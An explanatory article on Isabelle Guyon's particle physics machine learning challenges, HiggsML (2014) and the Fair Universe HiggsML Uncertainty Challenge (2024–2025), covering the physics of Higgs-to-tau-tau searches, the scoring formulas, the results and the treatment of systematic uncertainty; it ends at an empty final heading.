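# Isabelle Guyon's particle physics challenges: HiggsML (2014) and the Fair Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge (2024–2025)

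## The measurement behind both challenges, and Guyon's part in them

HiggsML and the Fair Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge are public machine learning competitions on the same particle physics problem, which is to pick out the rare proton collisions that produce a Higgs boson that decays into two tau particles. In the Standard Model, the reference theory of particle physics, the Higgs boson is responsible for the mass of the other elementary particles. A tau is a heavy, short-lived relative of the electron.

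HiggsML ran from May to September 2014 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and 1,785 teams took part, according to the HiggsML site. Entrants sorted simulated collisions into Higgs and non-Higgs, and the scoring formula assumed that physicists know exactly how many non-Higgs collisions to expect. The Fair Universe challenge ran from September 2024 to March 2025. Its organisers distorted the test data by undisclosed amounts and scored the error range that each entrant's program put around its estimate of the number of Higgs bosons.

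Isabelle Guyon helped to organise both challenges. She is a director and research scientist at Google DeepMind and a professor of artificial intelligence at Université Paris-Saclay. Many people know her for support vector machines, a method that separates two classes of data by the boundary with the widest margin. She developed it at Bell Labs in the 1990s with Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Algorithms that learn and classify* (2020). She also founded ChaLearn and is its president. *ChaLearn HEP competitions*, her slides for a 2015 talk at the physics laboratory CERN, describes it as a Californian non-profit that has run machine learning challenges since 2005, with high energy physics as one of four tracks. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, credits her with launching its competition track in 2017, when she was general chair, and with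 pushing for its track on datasets and benchmarks in 2021.

### Who organised what

The 2014 organisers were Claire Adam-Bourdarios, Glen Cowan, Cécile Germain, Isabelle Guyon, Balázs Kégl and David Rousseau. Some were physicists on ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the others came from machine learning. The ATLAS Collaboration's poster *the HiggsML challenge* (2014) lists four more people alongside them, three from ATLAS at CERN and one from the French computing institute INRIA. FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* page lists 21 organisers for the later competition, of whom only Guyon and Rousseau were among the six from 2014.

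It is hard to say what Guyon did, because the papers are collective, list their authors alphabetically, and don't separate her contribution from anyone else's. *Higgs Machine Learning Challenge* (Rousseau, 2015) dates the first idea to September 2012 without saying whose it was. Her connection to the 2024 competition is slightly better documented. Guyon coordinated HUMANIA, a research chair to which the French research agency gave 600,000 euros. The chair helps maintain Codabench, the platform that hosted the competition, and *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge Competition* (Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges its funding. The same paper cites earlier work from 2019 by Guyon, Germain, Rousseau and Victor Estrade on classifiers that take systematic errors into account.

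### Why two taus, and why they are hard to see

The ATLAS and CMS experiments announced the Higgs boson in 2012, after seeing it decay into pairs of bosons, the particles that carry forces. Whether fermions, the particles that make up matter, also get their mass from the Higgs boson was a separate question. Physicists had good indirect evidence for quarks, because the rate at which the LHC produces Higgs bosons depends on how quarks interact with them. They had very little evidence for leptons (the electron, the muon, the tau and their neutrinos). In *Learning to discover*, the guide for entrants, Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues (2014) remark that one could well imagine leptons getting their mass from an entirely different mechanism. The organisers judged the electron and the muon too light for ATLAS to measure their link to the Higgs boson, so the tau was the lepton to test. ATLAS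 had reported its first evidence of Higgs bosons decaying into taus only in late 2013, and the 2014 competition reused simulated events from that analysis.

A tau decays before it reaches the detector, into an electron and two neutrinos, a muon and two neutrinos, or a small bundle of hadrons (particles made of quarks) and one neutrino. Both competitions used collisions in which one tau decayed into an electron or muon and the other into hadrons, which physicists treat as a single object, the "hadronic tau". Each event, the record of one proton-proton collision, is one row of a table that lists the momentum of the electron or muon, the hadronic tau, and up to two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from an energetic quark or gluon.

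The row also contains the missing transverse energy, which is used to account for neutrinos. Neutrinos pass through the detector unrecorded, but the momenta at right angles to the beam must add up to zero. Physicists therefore add up these momenta for everything they measured, and estimate that the neutrinos carried away whatever momentum would bring the total to zero. This method doesn't work along the beam, because too many particles escape down the beam pipe.

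The mass of the parent particle is $m = \sqrt{E^2 - p^2}$ (in units where the speed of light is 1), where $E$ and $p$ are the total energy and momentum of its decay products. For a Higgs boson, this is close to 125 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. But the momenta of the three neutrinos have nine components in all, and the missing transverse energy provides only two numbers, so physicists approximate the mass. The "visible mass" leaves the neutrinos out, and a more elaborate estimate averages over the directions and energies that the neutrinos could plausibly have had. Quantities like these, computed from the measured momenta, are the *derived features* in the data.

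The blur in the mass measurement matters mainly because Z bosons also decay to two taus, and these events are far more common than the Higgs boson's. The Z boson has a mass of 91 GeV and the Higgs boson 125 GeV, a gap of only about one standard deviation of the measurement. A Z event measured on the heavy side and a Higgs event measured on the light side can therefore be practically indistinguishable.

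Events with a Higgs boson decaying to two taus are the *signal*, and everything that resembles them is *background*. Bhimji and colleagues give the average make-up of one simulated dataset in the 2024 competition, which corresponds to about two weeks of LHC running:

| Source | Events |
|---|---|
| Higgs boson (signal) | 1,015 |
| Z boson | 1,002,395 |
| Pair of top quarks | 44,190 |
| Pair of other bosons | 3,783 |

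That is more than a thousand background events for each Higgs boson. The 2014 data had a similar mixture, but its third background came from W bosons, in events where the detector software had misidentified a particle.

### Learning from simulated collisions

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real collisions have no labels, because nobody can tell for certain from a single recorded event that it contained a Higgs boson and not a Z. In *How Machine Learning won the Higgs Boson Challenge*, Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues (2016) list the need to get labels from a simulator as one of the two ways in which the task differs from ordinary classification.

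The simulator first generates random proton collisions according to known physics, then follows the resulting particles through a virtual detector to produce the readings a real detector would give. In 2014 the events came from the official ATLAS simulation. The 2024 team used two public programs, Pythia for the collisions and Delphes for the detector. Delphes is less accurate but needs much less computing power, which let the team produce some 280 million events, about 350 times as many as in 2014.

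Simulation also makes up for the scarcity of the signal, because physicists can generate as many Higgs events as their computing budget allows. The proportion of Higgs events is then wrong, so the 2014 organisers gave each event a weight to correct it. The weights in any region of the data add up to the number of events that ATLAS should have seen there in 2012.

The trained classifier gives every event a score. In the simplest kind of analysis, the physicist counts the events that score above some threshold, and an excess over the expected background is evidence of signal. The expected background normally comes from simulation too, so a flaw in the simulator can distort both the selection of events and the interpretation of the count.

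To rank close to two thousand teams fairly, the 2014 competition used two leaderboards. Entrants used 250,000 labelled events for training and uploaded their classifications of another 550,000 unlabelled ones. Kaggle scored each upload on 100,000 of the unlabelled events for a public leaderboard and on the other 450,000 for a private one, which stayed hidden until the competition closed and then decided the prizes.

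The hidden half reduces the effect of luck on the final ranking. Teams made 35,772 submissions, about twenty each, and a team that tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the best public score has partly selected for chance agreement with those 100,000 events. The best entrants knew this and did not rely on the public ranking. In her slides on competition design, Guyon recommends the same arrangement, with immediate feedback on one set of data and final results on another, although the idea was not hers alone. The 2024 competition kept the principle but collected programs instead of answers. The organisers ran them on data that entrants never saw, then ran each team's chosen program again for the final ranking.

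A private leaderboard reveals overfitting, but in 2014 it could not reveal errors in the simulator, because the same simulator produced the training events and both sets of test events.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The event counts in the table show why that matters. If an analyst counted every event without using a classifier, the expected background would be about 1,050,000 events, and the count would vary randomly from one run to the next by roughly its square root, 1,025. The entire Higgs signal is 1,015 events, so chance alone could easily imitate or hide it. This is *statistical uncertainty*, the error from counting a finite number of random events. More data reduces it relative to the signal, because four times as many collisions quadruple the signal but only double the random variation. A good classifier also helps by discarding most of the background.

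Now suppose that chance plays no part, but the simulator puts the number of Z events 0.1% too low. That leaves about a thousand events unexplained, and an analyst who trusts the simulator will report twice as many Higgs bosons as there really were. Four times as much data does not help here, because the unexplained events quadruple along with the signal. This is *systematic uncertainty*, the error that comes from not knowing how far the simulation or the detector calibration is off. (Machine learning researchers often speak of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty, and Bhimji and colleagues use the two pairs of terms interchangeably.)

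Physicists describe each possible systematic error by a *nuisance parameter*, a number that sets its size. One example is the true rate of Z events relative to the simulated rate. Another is the energy calibration of the hadronic tau, which is harder to deal with because it also affects the derived features. If the detector reads tau energies too high, the approximate masses rise as well, and Z events start to look like Higgs events. Participants in the 2024 competition had to estimate the *signal strength*, written μ, which is the number of Higgs events divided by the number that the Standard Model predicts. The nuisance parameters matter only because they affect μ, and the data can partly constrain them.

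An estimate of μ needs an error range, and particle physicists usually use a 68.27% *confidence interval*. That percentage is the share of a normal distribution that lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If physicists could repeat the whole experiment many times and compute an interval each time, 68.27% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the *coverage*. Nobody can check the coverage with real data, because the true value is unknown, but it can be checked with simulated data by generating many *pseudo-experiments*, each simulating one run of the real experiment with a value of μ that the organisers have chosen.

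Suppose the true μ is 1, and 100 repeated measurements each give an estimate plus or minus 0.25. If the method is sound, about 68 of the intervals contain 1 (give or take five, since this count is random too). If an unnoticed calibration error then raises every estimate by 0.3, the intervals are as narrow as before, but only about 40 of them contain 1. Taking four times as much data shrinks the intervals to plus or minus 0.125 but leaves the shift at 0.3, so only about 8 in 100 contain the true value.

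An analyst who suspects such a shift can widen the intervals. Widening them to plus or minus 0.42 brings the count back to 68 but makes the measurement much less informative. It is better to estimate the shift from the data and subtract it, which keeps the intervals nearly as narrow as before. The 2024 score gave entrants a reason to try this, because it rewarded narrow intervals and penalised wrong coverage. The 2014 challenge did not involve intervals, and its data contained no such shift.

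## The 2014 HiggsML challenge: what it scored, what it found and what it left out

HiggsML opened on Kaggle on 12 May 2014 and closed on 15 September. Each event had 30 features: 17 measured quantities, such as the momentum of the hadronic tau, and 13 derived features that ATLAS physicists had chosen for their own analysis. The organizers provided weights for the 250,000 training events but withheld them for the 550,000 test events, because signal and background weights differ so much that entrants could have used them to infer the labels.

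### The approximate median significance

Scoring entrants on the share of events they classified correctly would have been useless. In *Introduction to the HEPML Workshop and the HiggsML Challenge*, Kégl, Rousseau and colleagues (2014) write that the 2012 data should contain about 500,000 background events and 1,000 signal events after a first selection. A program that labelled every event as background would therefore be right 99.8% of the time but find no Higgs bosons.

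The organisers scored how convincing a discovery the selected events would make, which is closer to what physicists want. Suppose a classifier selects events in which physicists expect $s$ signal events and $b$ background events. Without any Higgs bosons, the count would vary around $b$ by roughly $\sqrt{b}$, so the signal is an excess of about $s/\sqrt{b}$ standard deviations, or "sigma". In an example from the slides, the expected background is 100 and the count is 150, so the excess of 50 is 5 sigma, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. Chance alone would reach that threshold about once in 3.5 million experiments.

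The shortcut $s/\sqrt{b}$ is accurate only when $b$ is large and $s$ is much smaller than $b$. For other cases physicists use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed count is without any signal and with the amount of signal that fits it best. If the count is $n$, the significance comes out as $\sqrt{2(n\ln(n/b) - n + b)}$. A competition entry has no observed count, because nobody has run the experiment, so the organisers put in the expected count, $s+b$. The result approximates the median significance over many repetitions of the experiment, hence the name *approximate median significance*, or AMS. With one extra constant, this was the score:

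$$\text{AMS} = \sqrt{2\left[(s+B)\ln\frac{s+B}{B}-s\right]}, \qquad B = b+10$$

Here $s$ is the total weight of the signal events that the entrant correctly marked as signal, $b$ is the total weight of the background events wrongly marked as signal, and $B = b + 10$. Events marked as background count toward neither total, so any signal among them is missing from $s$.

The organisers added the constant 10 because, in preliminary runs, the AMS sometimes peaked for very small selections, where the estimate of $b$ depends on a handful of simulated events and is unreliable. Rousseau said in a 2015 talk at CERN that they did "not want to pick winners on their luck." A selection with $s = 3$ and $b = 0.3$ has an AMS of 3.1 without the constant, which would have been a respectable score, and 0.9 with it. For a selection with $s = 250$ and $b = 5{,}000$, the AMS is 3.5 either way.

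The AMS is awkward to train on. Most learning algorithms improve a classifier in small steps, each calculated from a sum of errors on individual events. The AMS is not such a sum, and it jumps whenever an event moves into or out of the selection. Most entrants, including the winner, therefore trained a classifier on a standard error measure, then chose the score threshold that gave the highest AMS on labelled events held out of the training. The best selections contained about 15% of the events.

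Some entrants tried to build the AMS into training. The ninth-placed team trained on a weighted version of a standard ranking measure that approximates the AMS, and another group proposed reweighting the events and retraining several times. In their 2016 paper on the results, Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues concluded that the two-stage approach had beaten direct optimisation, though they thought reweighting was worth exploring further.

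### The results

| Entry | AMS on the private test events |
|---|---|
| Gábor Melis, first place | 3.806 |
| Top ten | about 3.76 to 3.80 |
| Tianqi Chen and Tong He (team Crowwork) | 3.72 |
| XGBoost without any tuning, around 200th place | about 3.64 |
| TMVA, 782nd place | about 3.50 |

Melis's score was about 9% higher than that of TMVA, the machine learning package that particle physicists commonly used. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so running the collider for about 18% longer would bring a similar gain. Replacing TMVA with XGBoost at its default settings was enough to get nearly half of the improvement. XGBoost was a new program for boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. No entry came near an AMS of 5.

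Melis, a Hungarian software engineer, won by averaging the predictions of 70 neural networks. Each had three hidden layers of 600 units, and he trained them with dropout, which randomly switches off units so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Training took a day on one graphics card. Melis notes in *higgsml*, the page for his code, that 8 to 16 networks would have done almost as well.

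His main difficulty was telling whether a change had helped. Entrants usually judge a change by cross-validation, in which they split the labelled data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. *HEP, HEP, Hooray* (Melis, 2015) reports that the AMS varied by 0.15 in either direction from one part to the next, far more than the gain from most improvements. Melis therefore pooled the predictions from all five parts and computed a single AMS from the total selected signal and background. This is steadier than averaging five separate values, because the AMS is not additive and each small part gives a noisy estimate of $b$. He also repeated the procedure with new random splits.

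Melis evaluated his method with repeated cross-validation, then averaged the predictions of the many networks trained in the process to make his final entry. Averaging models added about 0.1 to his scores. When choosing between models, he gave the public leaderboard a weight of only 0.1. He also tried to optimise the AMS directly with genetic programming, which evolves formulas through random variation and selection, but these attempts "overfitted terribly".

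ATLAS's *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* (2014) describes Melis's entry as using very little feature engineering and no physics knowledge. That is true of what Melis added, but the derived features ATLAS supplied already contained a good deal of physics. According to Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues, his AMS falls by 13% without them, which would put it at about 3.3, well below TMVA's. Rousseau reports a larger drop, to below 3, but doesn't specify the classifier. The organisers counted this as a negative result for deep learning, which was supposed to make hand-built features unnecessary. Adding new features to the ones ATLAS supplied made little difference. The best known, which participants called CAKE, raised the AMS of boosted trees by about 0.01 and had no clear effect on Melis's networks.

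The three highest scores earned $7,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The ATLAS members of the organising committee also gave a special award for the most useful method to Chen and He, who had written XGBoost and released it to the other entrants early in the competition. Many of the top teams used it. In *Higgs Boson Discovery with Boosted Trees*, Chen and He (2015) report a final AMS of 3.71885, in the top 2%. (The organisers' 2016 paper credits them with 3.76, but ATLAS's announcement agrees with the lower figure.) The judges were choosing a tool for physicists, who retrain their classifiers often. XGBoost trained in minutes and needed little tuning, whereas the winning networks had taken months to tune. Melis himself told physicists that neural networks were not worth the trouble, and Rousseau concluded that boosted trees should remain their default choice.

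Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues regard a challenge like this as a large numerical experiment in which the organisers "crowd-source" the research, and they argue that it is a very effective way to answer a well-posed question. HiggsML showed how high an AMS one could reach on these data. It was less useful for explaining the scores, because each team had arrived at its own mixture of ideas by trial and error and, as Rousseau admits, it was difficult to work out afterwards which ideas had helped.

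After CERN published all 818,238 simulated events with their labels, Strong (2020) ran a more controlled comparison in *On the impact of selected modern deep-learning techniques*, adding newer neural network methods one at a time and averaging each result over six trainings. The final model matched Melis's score and was much quicker to train. As far as Strong knew, nobody had yet beaten 3.80581 under the conditions of the challenge. One paper had claimed 3.979, but Strong concluded that this AMS was probably calculated for twice the intended amount of data, which inflates it by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

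### How much the ranking means

The top ten scores lie within about 0.04 of one another. Kégl and colleagues estimate that the AMS of a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.04 on the private test events and 0.08 on the public ones. A newly simulated private test set of 450,000 events would therefore typically have moved an entry's score by about as much as the whole spread of the top ten.

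The order wasn't necessarily arbitrary, because all the teams classified the same test events, and a batch with background unusually hard to distinguish from signal would lower everybody's score together. The ranking depends on the difference between scores, which varies less when the scores are correlated. If two scores were independent, the standard deviation of their difference would be 0.057. With a correlation of 0.9 (a figure chosen for illustration), it would be 0.018, close to the gap of 0.02 between Melis and the runner-up, Tim Salimans. The scores alone therefore don't show whether Melis's method was better than Salimans's. Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues provide some further evidence that it was, having found that Melis's solution beat all the others at every threshold they applied. Luck probably played a larger part further down the top ten, where the scores were closer together.

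### The missing background uncertainty

The doubts about the ranking are all statistical. HiggsML did not test systematic uncertainty. The organisers, Adam-Bourdarios and colleagues, explain in a footnote to their guide for entrants that a real analysis has to deal with nuisance parameters, but that the challenge holds them fixed. They expected their simplifications, including the treatment of background uncertainty, to have "only a minor influence" on the search's sensitivity.

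Kégl's slides from December 2014, three months after the competition closed, contain an example in which the influence is anything but minor. ATLAS physicists sorted events into categories by hand before they applied a classifier, and in doing so they threw away a region where the AMS has a peak. In that region $s$ is 250 and $b$ is 5,000, so the significance is $250/\sqrt{5{,}000}$, or about 3.5 sigma. But the slides give the background as 5,000 plus or minus 500. The simplest way to include this error is to add its square to the variance from counting:

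$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{b+\sigma_b^2}} = \frac{250}{\sqrt{5{,}000+500^2}} \approx 0.5$$

With a 10% error in the background, an apparently strong hint of a new particle falls from 3.5 sigma to 0.5, which is not evidence of one. Four times as much data would raise the significance to 7.1 sigma if the background were known exactly, but would leave it at 0.5 if the error stayed at 10%. Even an error of 71 events, or 1.4%, would reduce the original 3.5 sigma to 2.5.

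The simple formula has limits of its own. Cowan (2012), in *Discovery sensitivity for a counting experiment with background uncertainty*, shows that it is reliable when $s$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are both much smaller than $b$, and here $\sigma_b^2$ is fifty times larger. The slides contain a revised AMS, also by Cowan, that does not need this approximation:

$$\text{AMS} = \sqrt{2\left((s+b)\ln\frac{s+b}{b_0}-s-b+b_0\right)+\frac{(b-b_0)^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

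$$b_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(b-\sigma_b^2+\sqrt{(b-\sigma_b^2)^2+4(s+b)\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

The new quantity $b_0$ is the background level that best explains the data if there is no signal. It has to fit both the count of $s+b$ events and the earlier estimate of $b$. The last term under the root is the penalty for moving away from that estimate. In the example, $b_0$ is about 5,245. A background 245 events higher than expected would explain nearly all of the excess of 250, and this increase is well within the background's error of 500. The revised AMS is 0.49, so the simple formula was good enough in this case.

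The example does not prove that the winning classifiers would have failed in a real analysis. The slides give the 10% error without deriving it, and ATLAS estimates much of its background from real data, not from simulation alone. But the 2014 score gave entrants no reason to prefer a selection that would hold up under such an error. For example, a selection with $s = 30$, $b = 100$ and the same 10% background error has a significance of 3 sigma if the error is ignored, below the larger selection's 3.5. With the error included, its significance is about 2 sigma, well above the larger selection's.

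According to Rousseau, the revised formula favoured small selections on the challenge data, which brought back the large random variation that the organisers had added the 10 to suppress. They therefore could not simply have switched to it. He said they had left out systematic errors deliberately, to help make an ATLAS analysis simple enough for non-physicists, and he thought the entrants' methods could also work with a score that included those errors. But in another talk that year, he said it was an "open problem" how to make a classifier avoid features or backgrounds that physicists simulate badly.

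The competition's format was also an obstacle. Kégl's slides list limitations of data challenges, including that the problem should not stray far from what existing software can solve and that entrants compete when they might have collaborated. The slides also mention a technical limitation, that the organisers could not run entrants' programs on a server. This was a serious restriction for systematic errors. Each team submitted one list of labels for one set of events, so the organisers could not test how its program's answer would change on data with a different calibration error.

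LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, tried to deal with simulation errors in a 2015 challenge. Entrants had to find a hypothetical decay of a tau into three muons, using some features that the organisers knew were simulated inaccurately. To keep entrants from exploiting those errors, the rules required each classifier to behave the same on real and simulated events of a different, well-understood decay. According to Rousseau, some entrants built classifiers that distinguished the two decays, passed the organisers' check on one, and exploited the differences between simulation and reality on the other, so LHCb had to change the rules halfway through.

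## The 2024 challenge: data with hidden biases and a score for honest intervals

Guyon and Rousseau returned to the 2014 data a few years later to study the systematic errors that the AMS had left out. In *Systematic aware learning* (2019), written with Estrade and Germain, they raised the energy of the hadronic taus in the test events by 3% and looked for the classifier that gave the smallest total error on μ. They compared an ordinary neural network with three methods for making a classifier insensitive to the shift: training it on a mixture of shifted data, penalising it whenever a small shift changed its output, and training it against a second network that was trained to predict the shift from that output. None of the three beat the ordinary network at the selection where the error was smallest.

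Estrade and colleagues suggest that this is because an analysis reaches its smallest error by rejecting most events, while the three methods are designed to be robust for all of them. The second network's task was also nearly impossible, because a single event contains hardly any trace of a miscalibration. Even for shifts of 10%, a network trained to tell shifted events from unshifted ones was right at most 55% of the time. Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021) studied the opposite approach, a classifier that uses information about the bias instead of being made insensitive to it. All three later joined the organisers of the 2024 challenge. By then physicists had proposed dozens of methods, but Bhimji and colleagues note that each paper used its own dataset, which made the methods hard to compare.

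A fair comparison required running entrants' programs on hidden data, which the 2014 organisers could not do. Guyon and Rousseau had since tried this in TrackML, a challenge to join about 100,000 measured points per collision into about 10,000 particle tracks. The first phase, on Kaggle in 2018, scored uploaded answers and drew 648 teams. The second also scored speed, so the organisers ran the programs themselves on Codalab, an open-source platform. Only seven entrants scored above zero. In *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge*, Amrouche, Basara and colleagues (2021) attribute this partly to Codalab's lower popularity, the extra work of submitting a program and the lack of log files for debugging.

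Codabench is the successor to Codalab. *Codabench* (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, 2021), which Guyon co-authored, explains that organisers can connect their own computers to the platform to run submissions. The Fair Universe project connected it to Perlmutter, a supercomputer with over 7,000 graphics processors at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory runs the project with Université Paris-Saclay, the University of Washington and ChaLearn, and the US Department of Energy has funded it since 2022, according to FAIR Universe's *Uncertainty aware large-compute-scale AI platform for high energy physics and cosmology*. After a toy version in October 2023 and a pilot in March 2024, the full competition ran from 12 September 2024 to 14 March 2025 as part of the NeurIPS competition track.

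### The task and the data

For each pseudo-experiment, an entrant's program received about a million unlabelled events and had to return the two ends of a 68.27% confidence interval for μ. The organisers chose true values of μ between 0.1 and 3, so entrants could not rely on the Standard Model value of 1. They also distorted the events by six undisclosed amounts.

Entrants had labelled events to practise on and the script the organisers used to distort them. The script produces a pseudo-experiment for any μ and any combination of the six biases, so entrants knew exactly how each bias works, but not how large it would be in the test data.

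Each event has 28 features, 16 measured and 12 derived. The most elaborate mass estimate from 2014 is missing because it takes too long to recompute each time the script changes the measured momenta. *FAIR Universe*, by Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues, documents the permanent public release. The team generated 280 million events, but the release contains about 220 million, of which 52 million are Higgs events.

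### The six biases

Each bias has a nuisance parameter. For every pseudo-experiment, the organisers drew its value at random from a distribution that they had published:

| Bias | What it changes | Typical size (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Tau energy scale | Momentum of the hadronic tau | 1% |
| Jet energy scale | Momentum of the jets | 1% |
| Soft missing energy | Adds random noise to the missing transverse energy | Log-normal, capped at 5 GeV |
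| Total background | Number of all background events | 0.1%, about 1,050 events |
| Top-pair background | Number of top-quark pairs | 2%, about 880 events |
| Di-boson background | Number of pairs of other bosons | 25%, about 950 events |

A pseudo-experiment at μ = 1 contains only about 1,015 Higgs events, and each of the three background biases is typically about as large as this signal. If an analyst just counted all the events, chance would cause an error of about 1.0 in μ, and the three background biases together would cause about 1.6. The resulting interval would be 3.9 wide, wider than the range of possible values.

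A classifier makes the background biases much less serious. In a selection with 250 signal and 5,000 background events, as in the 2014 example, a 0.1% background error is 5 events, or 2% of the signal. The energy scales remain a problem because they change which events the classifier selects.

### Following one tau-scale error

Suppose an event has a hadronic tau of 50 GeV, a muon of 40 GeV going the opposite way, and 30 GeV of missing energy in the direction of the tau, all at right angles to the beam. If the tau energy scale is 1% too high, the tau's momentum becomes 50.5 GeV and the missing energy falls by the same 0.5 GeV, to 29.5 GeV, even though the neutrinos have not changed.

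Some derived features change too. The visible mass, computed from the tau and the muon, rises from 89.4 to 89.9 GeV. The transverse mass, which combines the muon with the missing energy, falls from 69.3 to 68.7 GeV. The ratio of the muon's momentum to the tau's falls from 0.80 to 0.79. The combined transverse momentum of the tau, the muon and the missing energy stays at exactly 40 GeV, because the changes in the tau and the missing energy cancel.

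These changes are far too small to identify in one event, which is why the second network failed in 2019. But a program in the 2024 challenge received a million events that all had the same scale error, and could compare their distributions with the simulated ones. A jet-scale error leaves a different pattern, since it changes the missing energy but not the tau. Entrants could therefore try to estimate the biases from the pseudo-experiment.

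The simulated detector identifies hadronic taus only above a momentum of about 23 GeV, so the original data contain none below that. If the script multiplied every tau momentum by 1.01, this cutoff would move to 23.23 GeV, and a program could work out the scale error from the smallest momentum in the table. To prevent this, the organisers applied a threshold of 26 GeV to both taus and jets after the distortion. The script never raises the scale by more than 10%, which would move the original cutoff to 25.3 GeV, so the cutoff in the final data is always 26 GeV.

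The new threshold hides the answer but does not remove the bias. A scale error of 1% lifts taus between 25.74 and 26 GeV over the threshold and so adds events to the data. If, for illustration, 4% of the events lie in each GeV around the threshold, this adds about 11,000 events, roughly ten times the signal. Estrade and colleagues had found the same effect in the 2014 data, where the threshold was 22 GeV. They trained classifiers only on the 21 features that a tau-scale error leaves alone, expecting the systematic error to disappear. It disappeared only when they removed the threshold as well. (In their data the effect was negligible for the best selections, which reject most events near the threshold anyway.)

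### The baseline and where it fails

The organisers gave entrants a working program that ignores the biases. It trains a classifier, either XGBoost or a small neural network, and sorts the events into bins according to their scores. Labelled events held out of the training then provide the expected signal $s_i$ and background $b_i$ in each bin $i$ for μ = 1. If the simulation is right, the observed count $n_i$ varies randomly around

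$$\mu s_i + b_i$$

and the program reports the value of μ that makes all the observed counts together most probable. It derives the interval from how quickly that probability falls on either side. Several bins work better than a single count, because the bins with hardly any signal help to check the background and the bins with the highest scores determine μ.

A bias makes $s_i$ and $b_i$ wrong. Suppose the top bin should contain 250 signal and 5,000 background events, and a tau-scale error moves an extra 2% of background, or 100 events, into it. The program counts these events as Higgs bosons and, from this bin alone, estimates μ = 1.4. Its interval of plus or minus 0.29 allows only for chance, so it misses the true value of 1.

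Bhimji and colleagues suggest several ways to improve on this. An entrant could train the classifier on distorted events to make it more robust, or model the biases directly by making $s_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the nuisance parameters and fitting those parameters along with μ. Since the script can generate any number of examples, an entrant could also train a network to estimate μ and the six biases from a whole pseudo-experiment.

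### The quantile score

The organisers grouped the pseudo-experiments into trials. Within a trial, all 100 pseudo-experiments have the same true μ, but each has its own random biases. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, report that the team used 10 trials to score each submission during the public phase and 1,000 for the final ranking. The score depends on the average width $w$ of the intervals and on their coverage $c$:

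$$\text{score} = -\ln\left[(w+0.01)\,f(c)\right]$$

A higher score is better. Because of the logarithm, halving the width adds about 0.7 to the score, whether the intervals were wide or narrow. The constant 0.01 stops entrants from getting an infinite score by reporting zero-width intervals.

The penalty factor $f(c)$ allows for luck. With $N$ pseudo-experiments, the coverage of a perfectly sound method varies around 0.6827 with a standard error of

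$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6827 \times 0.3173}{N}}$$

which is 0.047 for $N = 100$. There is no penalty, meaning $f = 1$, as long as the coverage is within two standard errors of the target. Beyond that, let $x$ be the number of standard errors by which the coverage lies outside this band. Then

$$f = 1 + x^4 \ \text{ if coverage is too low}, \qquad f = 1 + x^3 \ \text{ if it is too high.}$$

For a trial with an average width of 0.46, about what the best entries achieved, the scores are:

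| Coverage | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.7 | −1.94 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| about 59% to 78% | 1 | 0.755 |
| 81.5% | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| 86.5% | 8.0 | −1.33 |

The penalties for incorrect coverage are severe. A program whose intervals are 0.46 wide but contain the true value of μ only half the time gets the same score as one with correct coverage and intervals 6.9 wide, more than twice the whole range of μ.

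Using a single μ for each trial also penalizes entrants who ignore the data and always report the same interval. If that interval covered 68.27% of the range from 0.1 to 3, its coverage would be perfect when averaged over many values of μ. But within any one trial, it contains the true value either every time, which gives a penalty factor of 113, or never, which gives a factor of about 26,000.

The organisers penalised high coverage less because particle physicists would rather overestimate an uncertainty than underestimate it. An interval that is too wide wastes data, but one that is too narrow can make a calibration error look like a discovery. Just outside the band, however, the formula penalises low coverage less, because $x^4$ is smaller than $x^3$ when $x$ is below 1. This is why 55% scores slightly better than 81.5% in the table, although the two are almost equally far from the target.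 The effect is small, at most about 0.08 in the score.

The width matters more, because an entrant who wants higher coverage normally has to widen the intervals, which also lowers the score. The table leaves out this effect by fixing the width at 0.46. Suppose a program's errors follow a normal distribution and its intervals are 0.46 wide at the correct coverage. Stretching them until they cover 86.5% makes them 0.69 wide, for a score of −1.72. Shrinking them until they cover 50% makes them 0.31 wide, for a score of −1.55. So for the same underlying estimates, the overconfident version scores better. The cautious version, which the organisers intended to favour, scores better only when the coverage is extremely wrong, at roughly 40% or 97%.

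The penalty-free band also gives entrants a small incentive to narrow their intervals. At 59% coverage, the intervals would be 18% narrower and a trial without a penalty would score 0.19 more. Going that far would not be worth the risk, because chance would push the coverage of about half the trials below the band. Bhimji and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to trade precision against coverage.

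### What the organisers simplified

The biases were "known unknowns". Entrants knew that there were six, what form each one took and how its size was distributed, but not the actual sizes. Analyses at the LHC can involve hundreds of systematic effects, and physicists may not have thought of all of them. As in 2014, the same simulator produced the training and test events, and the script then distorted the test events in the published ways. If Pythia generates too few jets in Z events, for example, it does so in both sets, so the score does not penalise a program for relying on the number of jets.

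The team simulated the detector with the less accurate Delphes and ran Pythia at "leading order", which calculates only the largest contribution to each process. Bhimji and colleagues think the data still keep the complexity of the original problem. They wanted systematic errors to matter more than statistical ones, which requires large pseudo-experiments, but this conflicted with their aim of making the data manageable for non-experts. Each program had about ten seconds of computing time per pseudo-experiment.

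## What the 2024 challenge found: the three best entries and their results

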